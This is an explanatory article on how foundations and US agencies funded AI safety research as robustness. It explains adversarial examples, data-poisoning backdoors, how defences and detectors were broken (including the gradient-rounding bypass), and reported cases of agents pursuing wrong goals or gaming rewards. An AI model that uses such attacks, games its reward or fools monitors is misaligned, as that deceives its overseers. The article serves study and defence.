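# Funding Calls That Treated AI Safety as Robustness

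## How a funding call sets a research topic, and what robustness means

A funding call is a public document in which a foundation or government agency invites research proposals or prize entries and states what is eligible. Agencies also call it a solicitation, a request for proposals or a broad agency announcement. From about 2015, philanthropists and US agencies issued a series of these calls for work on the safety of machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Much of the research they offered to fund was on robustness, the degree to which a system keeps behaving correctly when its inputs or surroundings differ from those it learned from.

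Robustness is one of several meanings of safety. An aircraft engineer may see little difference between the two words, but a researcher who worries about misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, will think robustness covers at most part of the problem. Academics need grants, and whoever writes a funding call decides which meaning gets funded.

### The parts of a call

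US rules set a minimum for what a federal funding call must contain. The *Broad agency announcement* section of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's purchasing rulebook, requires an agency to describe its research interest, give its selection criteria and their relative importance, set a period for submissions and explain how to prepare a proposal. The agency need not rank the proposals against one another, since they do not answer a common work statement. For grants, the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) required much the same information, including eligibility rules and the review process. These rules do not bind private foundations, which can write their calls as they like.

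The scope statement names the topic, and some scopes are much wider than others. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research at US universities, explains in its *Getting Started* guide that its programme descriptions are general and long-lasting, while its solicitations are more focused and usually expire. A wide scope has little influence on what researchers study, because someone with a project already under way can often make it fit by changing the vocabulary, which can fairly be called relabelling.

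An exclusion clause, which names work the funder will not pay for, is harder to get around. Exclusions also show how differently two funders can define robustness. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, excluded general robustness to noise from *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), its call for defences against deceptive inputs. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a call about vehicles, medical devices and other systems that contain machine learning, excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, which was GARD's whole purpose. Other exclusions have no bearing on the topic. GARD also excluded research that mainly yields "evolutionary improvements", but this is stock wording and not evidence of a decision about AI, since DARPA's Defense Sciences Office used almost the same sentence in a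 recent call for ideas on any topic that its other programmes had missed.

A funding call shapes research plans through the sections it requires. In 2023, NSF required four headed sections in every proposal (Components, Rationale, Safety Plan and Validation) and warned that it would return without review any proposal that lacked one. Applicants who had never considered the conditions under which a safety claim holds therefore had to write some down. Reviewers then use the call's criteria to choose among the remaining proposals. NSF's reviewers judged the same four sections, as well as two standing criteria, intellectual merit and benefit to society. Eligibility rules also determine who can take part. NSF accepted proposals from US universities and non-profit bodies, which excluded commercial AI laboratories.

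Success metrics apply after the award, and they may influence the research more than anything else in the call, because a team that knows how it will be scored will work to raise that score. DARPA regularly uses them. *The Heilmeier Catechism*, a list of eight questions that former DARPA director George Heilmeier wrote for anyone proposing a project, ends with a question about the mid-term and final "exams" that would check for success. In 2023, NSF set no common exam and let each applicant propose a way to validate the work.

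### Ways of paying

Funders also influence research through how they pay out the money, and these arrangements differ mostly in how late the funder can still refuse to fund the work.

A funder that gives a grant to a named researcher chooses the person and can discuss the project before agreeing to it. After paying the grant, the funder influences the work mainly through the prospect of renewal. Everyone else learns fairly little about what the funder wants, because it has written nothing addressed to them.

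In an open call, by contrast, the funder sets the topic publicly but doesn't choose who applies. The call reaches people the funder has never heard of, including some who became interested in the topic because funding was available.

A contract with milestones lets the funder keep control of the work after the award. DARPA split GARD's 48 months into three phases with rising goals. For images, a defence should recover more than 30% of the accuracy lost to an attack in the first phase, and more than 95% in the last. DARPA also reserved the right to fund proposals in increments, with an option to continue the work at the end of a phase. The categories overlap, since GARD began as an open call and DARPA could pay for the work by contract, grant or other agreement.

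A funder pays a prize after the work is done and controls little except the definition of winning. Entrants choose their own methods and bear the cost of failing. This keeps the funder's costs low but favours people who can afford to work unpaid. A prize also requires a result that judges can recognise.

### Four kinds of robustness

A self-driving car that reads road signs is exposed to every kind of failure that the calls describe.

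An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), DARPA's announcement of GARD, describes an altered stop sign that a human driver would have read correctly but a car's software took for a 45 mph speed limit sign. Adversarial robustness is robustness to inputs that someone chose in order to cause an error.

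Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it encounters in use, and it can happen without an attacker. For example, a car's software may be trained on dry roads and then used in snow. Engineers cannot list every such difference beforehand. The University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab has an NSF-funded project on a four-legged robot in unpredictable surroundings, and Dr. Matni of the lab is "okay with losing a few robots" if each loss improves the next round of design.

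Tail risk is the chance of rare events that cause very large harm. Suppose the car handles every scene except one in a million, say a lorry lying on its side across the road at dusk. Its average accuracy is very high, but the one failure may kill several people. A test set of 10,000 scenes has about a 1% chance of containing that lorry. NSF had this weakness in mind when it wrote that a fixed test set gives limited assurance under unprecedented conditions.

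A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model and that appears only when a particular trigger is present. An attacker might add photographs of stop signs with a small yellow sticker to the training data, all labelled "speed limit". A car using the model then reads ordinary stop signs correctly and passes its tests, but misreads the sign at the one junction where the attacker has put a sticker. The attacker acts before training, whereas the maker of an adversarial example usually starts from a finished model.

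### Why a chosen change does more damage than a random one

A very simple image classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight, adds the products, and labels the image "stop sign" if the total is above zero. Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a photograph of a stop sign scores 1.5.

Now suppose an attacker can change each pixel by 0.02, about five of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. The attacker darkens pixels with positive weights and brightens pixels with negative weights. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, but 10,000 of them lower it by 2.0, from 1.5 to −0.5, and the classifier no longer labels the image a stop sign.

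If a coin toss instead decides whether each pixel moves up or down by 0.02, the contributions of plus or minus 0.0002 largely cancel. Their sum has a typical size (one standard deviation) of 0.0002 times the square root of 10,000, or 0.02, which is a hundredth of the attacker's shift. Random noise would need a shift of 75 standard deviations to flip the answer, which in practice never happens. DARPA kept general noise out of GARD because an attacker can reliably produce inputs that noise would almost never produce.

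The argument comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They write the worst-case change as εmn, where ε is the limit on each pixel, m the average size of a weight and n the number of pixels. If ε and m stay fixed, the change grows in proportion to the number of pixels. When they attacked a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, with a much larger ε of 0.25, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a geometric version. The distance from an image to the boundary where a linear classifier changes its answer is the score divided by the length of the weight vector. In the example above that length is 1, so the boundary is 1.5 away. A plain mid-grey image of 10,000 pixels has a length of 50, so a step that is small relative to the image is enough to change the answer.

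The linear example shows why a large number of pixels favours an attacker, but it is much less clear whether the same arithmetic explains the failures of deep neural networks. Goodfellow and colleagues thought it did, because they took such networks to behave in largely linear ways. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test in which that assumption failed. Images and their adversarial versions lay in different linear regions of the network, and there was more non-linearity along the direction of attack than along a random one. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) lists rival explanations, including that networks rely on features that help to tell categories apart but are not robust.

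### Adversarial training

The best-known defence is adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked inputs so that it learns to resist them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that later work mostly refers to:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

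Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the model's weights, L a measure of error, and S the set of changes δ that the attacker may make. The inner part is a search for the worst input. It starts from a random point within the permitted range, then repeatedly moves each pixel a small step in the direction that increases the error and pulls back any pixel that has gone past its limit. The outer part adjusts the weights so that the model does better on that input. Training alternates between the two.

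For a linear classifier, the exact answer to the inner search is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which in the example is again 0.02 × 100 = 2.0. The outer fit must either raise correct scores above 2.0 or shrink unnecessary weights.

Early results were encouraging but partial. Goodfellow and colleagues cut a network's error on attacked handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained networks with random noise of the same size, and the error stayed at 86.2% in one version and 90.4% in another, roughly as expected from the coin-toss arithmetic. Mądry and colleagues later reached more than 89% accuracy on attacked digits, but only 46% on a harder set of small colour photographs.

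If the inner search finds the worst input, a low error guarantees robustness, but only to the changes in S, which a person has to choose. DARPA complained about this limit in the GARD call, saying that the method protected against changes measured in one predetermined way but that other kinds of attack still succeeded. For example, if S contains only faint changes spread over 10,000 pixels, it doesn't include a sticker on a stop sign.

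### Robust, and after the wrong thing

None of this addresses what a system is trying to do. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then placed it at random, the agent still got past the obstacles skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. It was still competent in the changed levels, but it had learned the wrong goal. Making the agent robust to small pixel changes would not have helped, because those changes leave the coin in the same place.

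One could fairly object that if correct behaviour means collecting the coin, the agent was not robust, and some alignment researchers accept this. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, call the problem "a specific form of robustness failure". The remedies can also be similar. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, and *CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that pursued the intended goal in the altered levels without any reward information there.

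The overlap has a limit. Suppose the game's designers had wanted the agent to collect coins but had rewarded it for reaching the right-hand wall. The agent would earn the full reward on every level, however they rearranged it, and still leave the coins behind. No test based on that reward could find a fault. Shah and colleagues call this kind of flaw specification gaming, and making the agent more robust only makes the unwanted behaviour more reliable.

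A failure can also do more harm when the system remains competent. In another experiment, Shah and colleagues tested another team's agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck and did little. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always chose the wrong order, it followed that partner capably and accumulated penalties. They argue that a more powerful system capably pursuing the wrong goal could be catastrophic.

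Robustness is still part of safety. A car deceived into accelerating past a stop sign can kill people whatever its goals are, and DARPA called such deception an "acute safety challenge". Michael Littman, who directed NSF's division for intelligent systems, told Federal News Network that NSF's 2023 programme sought software that "remains safe even as it continues to adapt". The programme took the safety engineering of bridges and airplanes as its model. Work on misalignment also needs robustness, because a monitor meant to catch a misbehaving model is of little use if that model can fool it.

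Funders had respectable reasons to pay for robustness under the name of safety. It was also convenient, because robustness can be scored. Milestones and prizes need something to count, and anyone can count how many images altered to fool a model it still gets right. Nobody could write down a comparable score for whether a system has the goals its developers intended. The calls are the best evidence of who chose to define safety as robustness. The effect of that choice on research is harder to establish, since an academic who took the money may have changed topic or only the title of the proposal.

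## Philanthropic grants for robustness, 2015 to 2023

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run organisation in Massachusetts that works on threats to human survival, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. It also called for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial" in an open letter that more than 8,000 people eventually signed. Elon Musk saw how many leading AI researchers had signed and gave the institute $10 million for this research. CSER (2015), a Cambridge research centre with Musk among its advisers, reported the gift on 15 January and expected most of the money to go to technical work.

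FLI's funding call soon followed. Its terms, as reported in Communications of the ACM, were loose. The institute planned to award $6 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $500,000, and would consider law, economics and education as well as computer science. A first-round proposal could be as short as 300 words. The call excluded work on "the standard goal of making AI more capable". FLI gave priority to research that would still apply if AI came to far exceed its abilities at the time. Work on a near-term problem also qualified if solving it was likely to be an important first step, and someone with a sound project on reliable software could easily make that case.

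Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker that grew out of the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, closely followed the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) 2015 call for proposals, which it regarded as the first formal call in the field. Its staff read the first-round proposals with help from an adviser, Dario Amodei, and concluded that $6 million would leave good ones unfunded, so Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. FLI chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants. FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched* gives the total as about $7 million, while its later summary, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million.

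In its account of the grant, Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some winning projects would have found money elsewhere, which suggests that some applicants were relabelling research they already meant to do. This didn't worry Open Philanthropy much, because it also wanted academics to see AI safety as a field worth entering. Some applicants complained that they could not tell which research was eligible. Others disliked the budgets, since FLI had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds, and Open Philanthropy suspected that this partly explained why deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, was somewhat under-represented among the winners.

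Grantees had to report their progress once a year but did not have to pass a test. Open Philanthropy did not expect to know with confidence whether the projects were succeeding.

### Robustness as doing what people want

FLI published a list of research priorities with the call. The journal version, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), described robustness very broadly: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It divided the computer science research into four areas, according to how a system can fail.

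- **Verification** means proving that a system has certain formal properties.
- **Validity** means making sure that a system which meets its formal requirements doesn't also do things nobody wanted.
- **Security** means preventing deliberate manipulation by unauthorised people.
- **Control** means keeping the ability to correct a system after it has started to operate.

The difference between verification and validity matters most here. A verification theorem has the form "if φ, then ψ", where φ stands for assumptions about the environment and ψ for requirements on the system's behaviour. For a self-driving car, φ might be that the road is dry and ψ that the car stops within 40 metres. An engineer can prove the theorem and still have a dangerous car, because distribution shift, such as snowfall, can make φ false.

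Alternatively, φ may hold but ψ may be the wrong requirement. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible. It can do very well by repeatedly dumping the same dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. No proof would catch this, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check ψ against. It is the same fault as rewarding the CoinRun agent for reaching the wall when the designers wanted the coin.

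In 2015, misalignment counted as a robustness problem, and Russell and colleagues devoted much of their discussion of the long term to it. They wanted research on how a system might learn human values, on designs that would not resist being switched off, and on how learned versions of human concepts would carry over to radically new contexts. On security, they wrote mostly about software flaws, intrusions and malware, and barely mentioned adversarial examples.

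The projects were nearly as varied as the priorities. The same round paid for a code of ethics for AI researchers and a study of tax policy in a fully automated economy. But at least six of the 37 projects dealt with robustness in roughly the same sense as the later calls.

Thomas Dietterich, then president of the main scientific society for AI, proposed algorithms that would notice unexpected changes in the world, rule out unsafe actions before pursuing their objective, and ask people for help. Percy Liang of Stanford received $255,160 (Kumar 2016, *AI Researcher Percy Liang*). He objected that existing methods handled only one specified set of test conditions, so a driving system that did well in most weather might fail arbitrarily badly in a natural disaster. Stefano Ermon worked on methods of reasoning under uncertainty that come with a certificate of accuracy, and André Platzer worked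 on extending a verification tool he had already applied to an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

Benjamin Rubinstein's project was the closest to what DARPA would later want. He proposed software to find weaknesses in learning systems, and treated both evading a trained model and poisoning its training data as optimisation problems. The method he named resembles the inner search of adversarial training.

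### A detector, and what it could detect

*AI Researcher Fuxin Li* (Kumar, 2016) reports that Li, of Oregon State University, received a small robustness grant of $121,642 to work out when a deep network will be wrong. Earlier researchers had mostly tried to make networks label attacked images correctly. Li's team doubted that this could ever be safe enough, because there are far more possible attacked images than ordinary ones, so they tried to detect the attacks instead. Their detector took signals from the network's early layers and checked, in several stages, whether an image seemed to come from the same distribution as ordinary images.

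The results in the Future of Life Institute's *Making Deep Learning More Robust* look strong. Its detector for attacked images ranked a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random ordinary one more than 96% of the time. It caught 90% of attacked images while wrongly flagging fewer than 10% of ordinary ones. A blur that replaces each pixel with the average of its three-by-three neighbourhood also repaired most of the attacked images.

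How useful the detector is depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a robot sees 10,000 images, and someone has altered ten of them. The detector would catch about nine of the ten. At a false alarm rate of 10%, it would also flag about 1,000 ordinary images, so a robot that stopped at every alarm would get little done.

The attackers in these tests also did not have to evade a detector. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner designed attacks that took the detector into account and defeated ten published detection methods, including Li's. Wagner later received one of Open Philanthropy's robustness grants.

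### Distribution shift joins a list of accidents

In 2016 Amodei, by then at Google, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with co-authors from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Two of them, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had been named as FLI grantees the year before. The paper is about accidents, which it defines as unintended harmful behaviour that results from poor design. Amodei and his co-authors wanted problems that machine learning researchers could start work on at once, without taking a view on superintelligence.

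"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an office cleaning robot to illustrate five safety problems. The robot might knock over a vase because its objective did not mention vases. It might hide a mess instead of cleaning it up if its reward depended on seeing no mess. People might be unable to check its work often enough to train it well. It might put a wet mop in an electrical socket while trying out new methods. It might also learn habits in an office that would be dangerous on a factory floor, a problem known as distribution shift.

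Distribution shift suited academics because statisticians had already studied it for years. A standard method assumes that the right answer for a given image stays the same and only the mix of images changes. The researcher then gives each training example a weight:

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{use}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

Here $p_{\text{train}}(x)$ is how common inputs like x are in training, and $p_{\text{use}}(x)$ is how common they are in use. Suppose 1% of a car's training images show snow, but the owner lives where half of all driving is on snow. Each snow image gets a weight of 0.50 / 0.01 = 50, and each of the others gets 0.50 / 0.99, or about 0.5. In a set of 10,000 images, the 100 snow images count as much as the other 9,900 together, so anything odd about those 100 has a large effect on the result.

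If the training set contains no snow at all, the formula divides by zero and the method cannot be used. This case matters most for safety, because a model can perform badly on unfamiliar inputs while remaining confident. Amodei and colleagues therefore also asked for systems that recognise when they cannot handle an input reliably and then act cautiously or consult a person, much as Dietterich had proposed.

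"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" narrowed what counted as robustness. Russell and colleagues had grouped false assumptions and wrong requirements under validity, which they treated as part of robustness. Amodei and colleagues separated the two, so a robot with the wrong objective had a different kind of problem from a robot in an unfamiliar building. A researcher could now work on AI safety by studying only how systems behave in unfamiliar environments. The paper left attacks by malicious people out of its five accident problems and mentioned them separately as a related security problem. Adversarial robustness, which Open Philanthropy went on to fund heavily, therefore needed its own justification.

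### Choosing researchers instead of proposals

After 2015, Open Philanthropy began choosing academics itself. In May 2017, according to its *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang*, it awarded Liang $1,337,600 over four years to support him and about three graduate students. He expected to spend about 20% of his research time on the work.

Open Philanthropy published an unusually full account of this choice. In March 2017 it gave Liang a $25,000 planning grant to fund the time he needed for its grant process. He described the problems he planned to study, why they mattered and how he might make progress. Two technical advisers read the description and recommended funding the work, although they disagreed with Liang, and with each other, about some parts. Open Philanthropy decided to leave the agenda open and argue about it as the work went on, with detailed updates every six months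 and informal conversations about once a month.

The first of the four topics was robustness to adversarial attacks. The others were verification, models that indicate when they are uncertain, and instructing AI systems in ordinary language. Liang thought the general principles were reasonably likely to matter for catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy noted that this would be much harder to evaluate than progress on the topics, and the same is true of every grant in this section.

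In the grant's first year Aditi Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang published *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018). Most defences at the time were known to work only against the attacks their inventors had tried. Raghunathan and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits together with a proof that no attack changing each pixel by up to 0.1 could push its error above 35%. That limit is terrible for digit recognition, but it also covers attacks nobody has invented yet. The result is a verification theorem of the form Russell and colleagues described, in which φ is the assumption that the attacker changes each pixel by no more than 0.1.

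### What worst-case performance could show

Open Philanthropy stated its reason for funding adversarial work most directly when it gave $100,000 to Stanford for research by the cryptographer Dan Boneh and his doctoral student Florian Tramèr. It wrote that machine learning security probes the worst-case performance of learned models, and that it considered such work a promising way to ensure that models are "doing the right thing" in a generalisable way. It gave this reason in a single sentence and did not spell out the argument behind it.

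1. A model can pass ordinary tests without having learned what its developers wanted it to learn.
2. A deliberate search for the model's worst performance will find failures that ordinary tests miss.
3. If the model holds up under such a search, this is evidence that it is doing the right thing and will go on doing it in new situations.
4. What researchers learn in this way about image classifiers will carry over, at least partly, to much more capable systems.

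Premises 1 and 2 are well supported. The CoinRun agent scored well throughout training even though it had learned to run to the right rather than to reach the coin. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model failed on almost every attacked digit, and no ordinary test set would have revealed this.

Catherine Olsson, who later handled several of Open Philanthropy's robustness grants, argued that adversarial examples are worth studying as proofs of concept. Writing as catherio (2019) in *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models*, she called most of the usual justifications for studying them "overly literal". She argued that if a system is safe only as long as its classifier never makes an obvious mistake, one adversarial example shows that the system is unsafe, whether or not a real attacker would ever alter those particular pixels.

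This is a good argument about models that fail the test. Premise 3 is about models that pass, and it is much weaker.

Take two agents that play CoinRun perfectly on the training levels, where the coin is always at the right-hand end. Agent A goes to the coin and agent B goes to the right-hand end. Let L be 1 if the agent misses the coin and 0 if it gets it, and let S contain only small changes to the pixels. No change in S moves the coin, so if both agents can ignore a little noise,

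$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(A, x+\delta) = \max_{\delta \in S} L(B, x+\delta) = 0$$

Both agents get a perfect worst-case score, so the score does not show which goal either one has learned. Better attacks would not help, because S contains no failures for them to find.

If S also includes the changes that put the coin somewhere else, A's worst-case loss is still 0, but B's rises to 1. Worst-case testing can therefore reveal something about goals, provided S includes a situation where the intended goal and the learned goal call for different actions. Whoever draws up S has to think of that situation or allow enough variety for the search to find it. This is easy in a game with one coin, but much harder for a system that writes software or manages money, because such a system could have learned many goals that all produce the same good behaviour in training.

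A second difficulty is that when the changes in S are large enough to alter the situation, somebody has to decide what the system ought to do in each new one. This is the validity problem from 2015, and searching for worst cases doesn't solve it. It doesn't arise when an attacker alters a photograph of a cat imperceptibly, because the right answer is still "cat" and researchers can score any number of attacks without further judgement.

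So resisting small changes to images says almost nothing about a capable system's goals. Two other defences of the research survive this conclusion.

One argument is that small changes are a practice problem. They make up about the simplest set S that anyone can write down, and if researchers cannot secure a model against them, they are unlikely to do better with a set that nobody can write down. Progress has been slow, as Mądry and colleagues' results on colour photographs suggest. But the practice is useful only if the methods transfer, and adversarial training depends on a set S small enough to search by making small changes to pixels, so researchers learn more from failing at the easy problem than they would from solving it.

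The other defence concerns the models that people use to supervise AI systems. Russell and colleagues warned that a sufficiently capable system might manipulate its own reward signal. If a learned model sets the reward by scoring the system's work, training the system to earn high scores is also a search for work that the scoring model overrates. This puts the system in the attacker's position, even though no person is attacking. The scoring model's robustness is therefore a safety matter. But this is an argument for robust supervisors, and it leaves open what a robust supervised system is trying to do. Such an attacker also has no reason to keep its changes small.

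Open Philanthropy had two other reasons for the gift that do not depend on any of this. It thought Tramèr was a very strong student, and it hoped that funding areas relevant to AI safety would move the field in a good direction. It called the gift a "small nudge". These reasons may well be enough to justify giving $100,000 to a promising student.

### Thirteen researchers and one sentence

Open Philanthropy later recommended at least 15 grants to 13 researchers for academic research on adversarial robustness. Most of the grants ran for three years.

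Some details come from records outside Open Philanthropy's own site. Good Ventures' *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research* dates Robin Jia's grant to August 2021, and Longterm Wiki's *Grant* gives the same month for Shibani Santurkar's. Cihang Xie's second grant paid for two graduate students, according to Good Ventures' *University of California Santa Cruz — Adversarial Robustness Research (2023)*. Chaowei Xiao moved from Arizona State University to Wisconsin after using less than a tenth of his $200,000 grant. Good Ventures' *Arizona State University — Adversarial Robustness Research* shows that the remaining $180,707 went with him in March 2024, more than a year and a half after the award.

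| Researcher and institution | Amount | Awarded | Stated purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry, MIT | $1,430,000 | – | Adversarial robustness, to improve AI safety | Open Philanthropy |
| Ludwig Schmidt, Washington | $730,000 | – | The same, early-career | Open Philanthropy |
| Dimitris Tsipras, Stanford | $330,792 | – | The same, early-career | Open Philanthropy |
| Shibani Santurkar, Stanford | $330,792 | August 2021 | Adversarial robustness | Longterm Wiki |
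| Dawn Song, Berkeley | $330,000 | – | Adversarial robustness, to improve AI safety | Open Philanthropy |
| David Wagner, Berkeley | $330,000 | – | The same | Open Philanthropy |
| Zico Kolter, Carnegie Mellon | $330,000 | – | The same | Open Philanthropy |
| Robin Jia, Southern California | $320,000 | August 2021 | Adversarial robustness and out-of-distribution generalisation, to improve AI safety | Open Philanthropy |
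| Matthias Hein, Tübingen | $300,000 | – | Adversarial robustness, to improve AI safety | Good Ventures |
| Cihang Xie, Santa Cruz | $265,000 | January 2021 | The same, early-career | Open Philanthropy |
| Cihang Xie, second grant | $114,000 | January 2023 | Adversarial robustness in AI systems | Good Ventures |
| Chaowei Xiao, Arizona State | $200,000 | August 2022 | Adversarial robustness in machine learning | Good Ventures |
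| Aditi Raghunathan, Berkeley | $87,829 | August 2021 | Adversarial robustness, to improve AI safety (postdoctoral) | Open Philanthropy |
| Aditi Raghunathan, Carnegie Mellon | $343,235 | – | Adversarial examples | Open Philanthropy |
| Xiangyu Zhang, Purdue | $170,000 | – | Robustness of language models to attack | Open Philanthropy |
| **Total** | **$5,611,648** | | | |

Mądry's group received about a quarter of the money. Open Philanthropy also funded research less central to robustness. By its own account, it recommended $1,145,000 for Pieter Abbeel and Aviv Tamar at Berkeley to study how generative models, which learn to produce data resembling their training data, could aid robustness and interpretability. It also granted Andrew Lohn $15,000 to write a paper on robustness in safety-critical systems. These grants, Liang's two grants and the gift for Boneh and Tramèr bring the total to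 about $8.2 million, although Liang, Abbeel and Tamar spent part of their share on other topics.

Open Philanthropy justified at least ten of the 15 grants in the same way, saying that the research was on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety". It did not explain how the research would improve safety, which danger it would reduce, or what result would count as progress. The phrase is missing from the descriptions of Xiao's grant and Xie's second one, where the purpose is simply adversarial robustness. For most of these awards, the only published argument is the sentence about Boneh and Tramèr, which was written for a gift less than a fiftieth the size of the total.

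The grants cover a narrower topic than any of the earlier documents. Distribution shift was on the 2016 list of accidents, and Open Philanthropy had identified "robustness to context changes" as promising in 2015, but only Jia's grant mentions anything similar.

It is not known how Open Philanthropy chose these researchers. Its grant descriptions name an investigator but mention no competition, and they include no account of the selection like the one it gave for Liang. Several recipients were already prominent in the subject. Mądry had co-developed the best-known version of adversarial training, and Wagner had helped to break many of the published defences. Others were at the start of their careers, which fits the aim Open Philanthropy stated in Liang's case, of building a pipeline of younger researchers. If it mainly wanted to bring good people closer to AI safety, it may not have cared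 much whether robustness was the right problem. That would be a sensible policy, but the grant descriptions set out a different one.

### The 2021 call for alignment research

Open Philanthropy did issue a public call in October 2021, but asked for something else. Its *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* offered up to $1 million over two years, with proposals due in January 2022. (An earlier draft had set the limit at $750,000.) Anyone could apply, including people in industry and people with no institution.

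Open Philanthropy kept robustness in its definition of alignment, which was the task of building systems that are more capable than their designers and still "robustly try to do what their designers intended". It had used nearly the same words in the reading list for its AI Fellows. This is close to what Russell and colleagues had meant by robustness in 2015. An image classifier that withstands small changes to its input is far from meeting this definition, since it isn't more capable than its designers and doesn't try to do anything.

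The call invited proposals in four research directions, which abergal (2021), in *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*, listed as follows:

- measuring and forecasting risks;
- techniques for enhancing human feedback, which people use to train systems on tasks that are hard to score automatically;
- interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model;
- truthful and honest AI.

None of the four directions is named for any kind of robustness, and proposals had to fit one of them, so the list largely excluded robustness work. A robustness researcher could have tried to apply under the measurement of risks, but would have had to present the work as something other than resistance to attack.

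Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* dates the awards that followed to April 2022 and lists a total of $14,459,002. Another Open Philanthropy version of the page lists $15,700,072. On the higher figure, this call paid out nearly three times as much as all 15 robustness grants combined. Its recipients included David Bau and Roger Grosse for interpretability and Samuel Bowman for human feedback. Michael Wellman of Michigan, who had won an FLI grant in 2015 to study the risks of automated trading, received money for measuring and forecasting risks.

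Open Philanthropy backed robustness and alignment research at the same time, though it advertised only the alignment work. At least three of the robustness grants date from August 2021, two months before the alignment call. Xiao's grant came four months after the alignment awards, and Xie's second came five months after Xiao's. Open Philanthropy later helped fund NSF's 2023 programme.

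## DARPA's programme on defences against deceptive inputs, 2019 to 2024

In February 2019 DARPA announced GARD, its programme on defences against deceptive inputs. DARPA published numerical targets, paid for a shared test, and assigned the scoring to people who were not building the defences. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, had chosen researchers and mostly left them to work.

In the call, DARPA described an arms race in which new attacks soon bypassed each new defence, and wrote that the field "now appears increasingly pessimistic". It added that recent theory suggested attacks on deep networks might be inevitable.

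### Defences that only looked robust

Some of the best evidence for this pessimism came from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), in which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. The defences' inventors had claimed robustness to white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights. Seven of the nine relied on a flaw that Athalye and colleagues called obfuscated gradients. Their new attacks defeated six of those seven completely and one partly, within the limits on the attacker that each defence's inventors had set.

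A gradient here is a list of numbers, one for each pixel, showing how a slight change in that pixel affects the model's error. Most strong attacks follow the gradient, as does the inner search of adversarial training. If a defence makes the gradient useless, these attacks find nothing and the defence gets an excellent score. But the adversarial examples still exist, and a different attack may find them.

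In the earlier example, a classifier of 10,000-pixel images gave a stop sign a score of 1.5. If a defender rounds every pixel value to the nearest 0.1 before classifying the image, a very slight change to a pixel usually has no effect, because the rounded value stays the same. The gradient is therefore zero, and the attacker's software can't use it to work out how to change the pixels.

But if the pixel values are evenly spread, a change of 0.02 pushes about one pixel in five over a rounding boundary, and each of those pixels moves by a full 0.1. The average effect is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 per pixel, the same as without rounding. The score still falls by about 2.0, and the classifier still misses the stop sign. To find this attack, the attacker only has to calculate the gradient as if there were no rounding.

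Athalye and colleagues used a general version of this trick. They ran each image through the defended model as usual, but when they worked backwards to get the gradient, they replaced the step that had no usable gradient with a smooth approximation. For defences that altered the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. For defences that put the image through a long loop of processing, they rewrote the search in different variables to keep the gradient usable.

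Accuracy under attack fell to 0% for four of the seven defences and to 5% and 9% for two more. The seventh, for handwritten digits, kept 55%. Both defences without the flaw used forms of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' version kept 47% accuracy on small colour photographs, and a variant of it kept 15% against changes about half as large. Athalye and colleagues left out defences with mathematical proofs, including the one that Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang published during Liang's Open Philanthropy grant.

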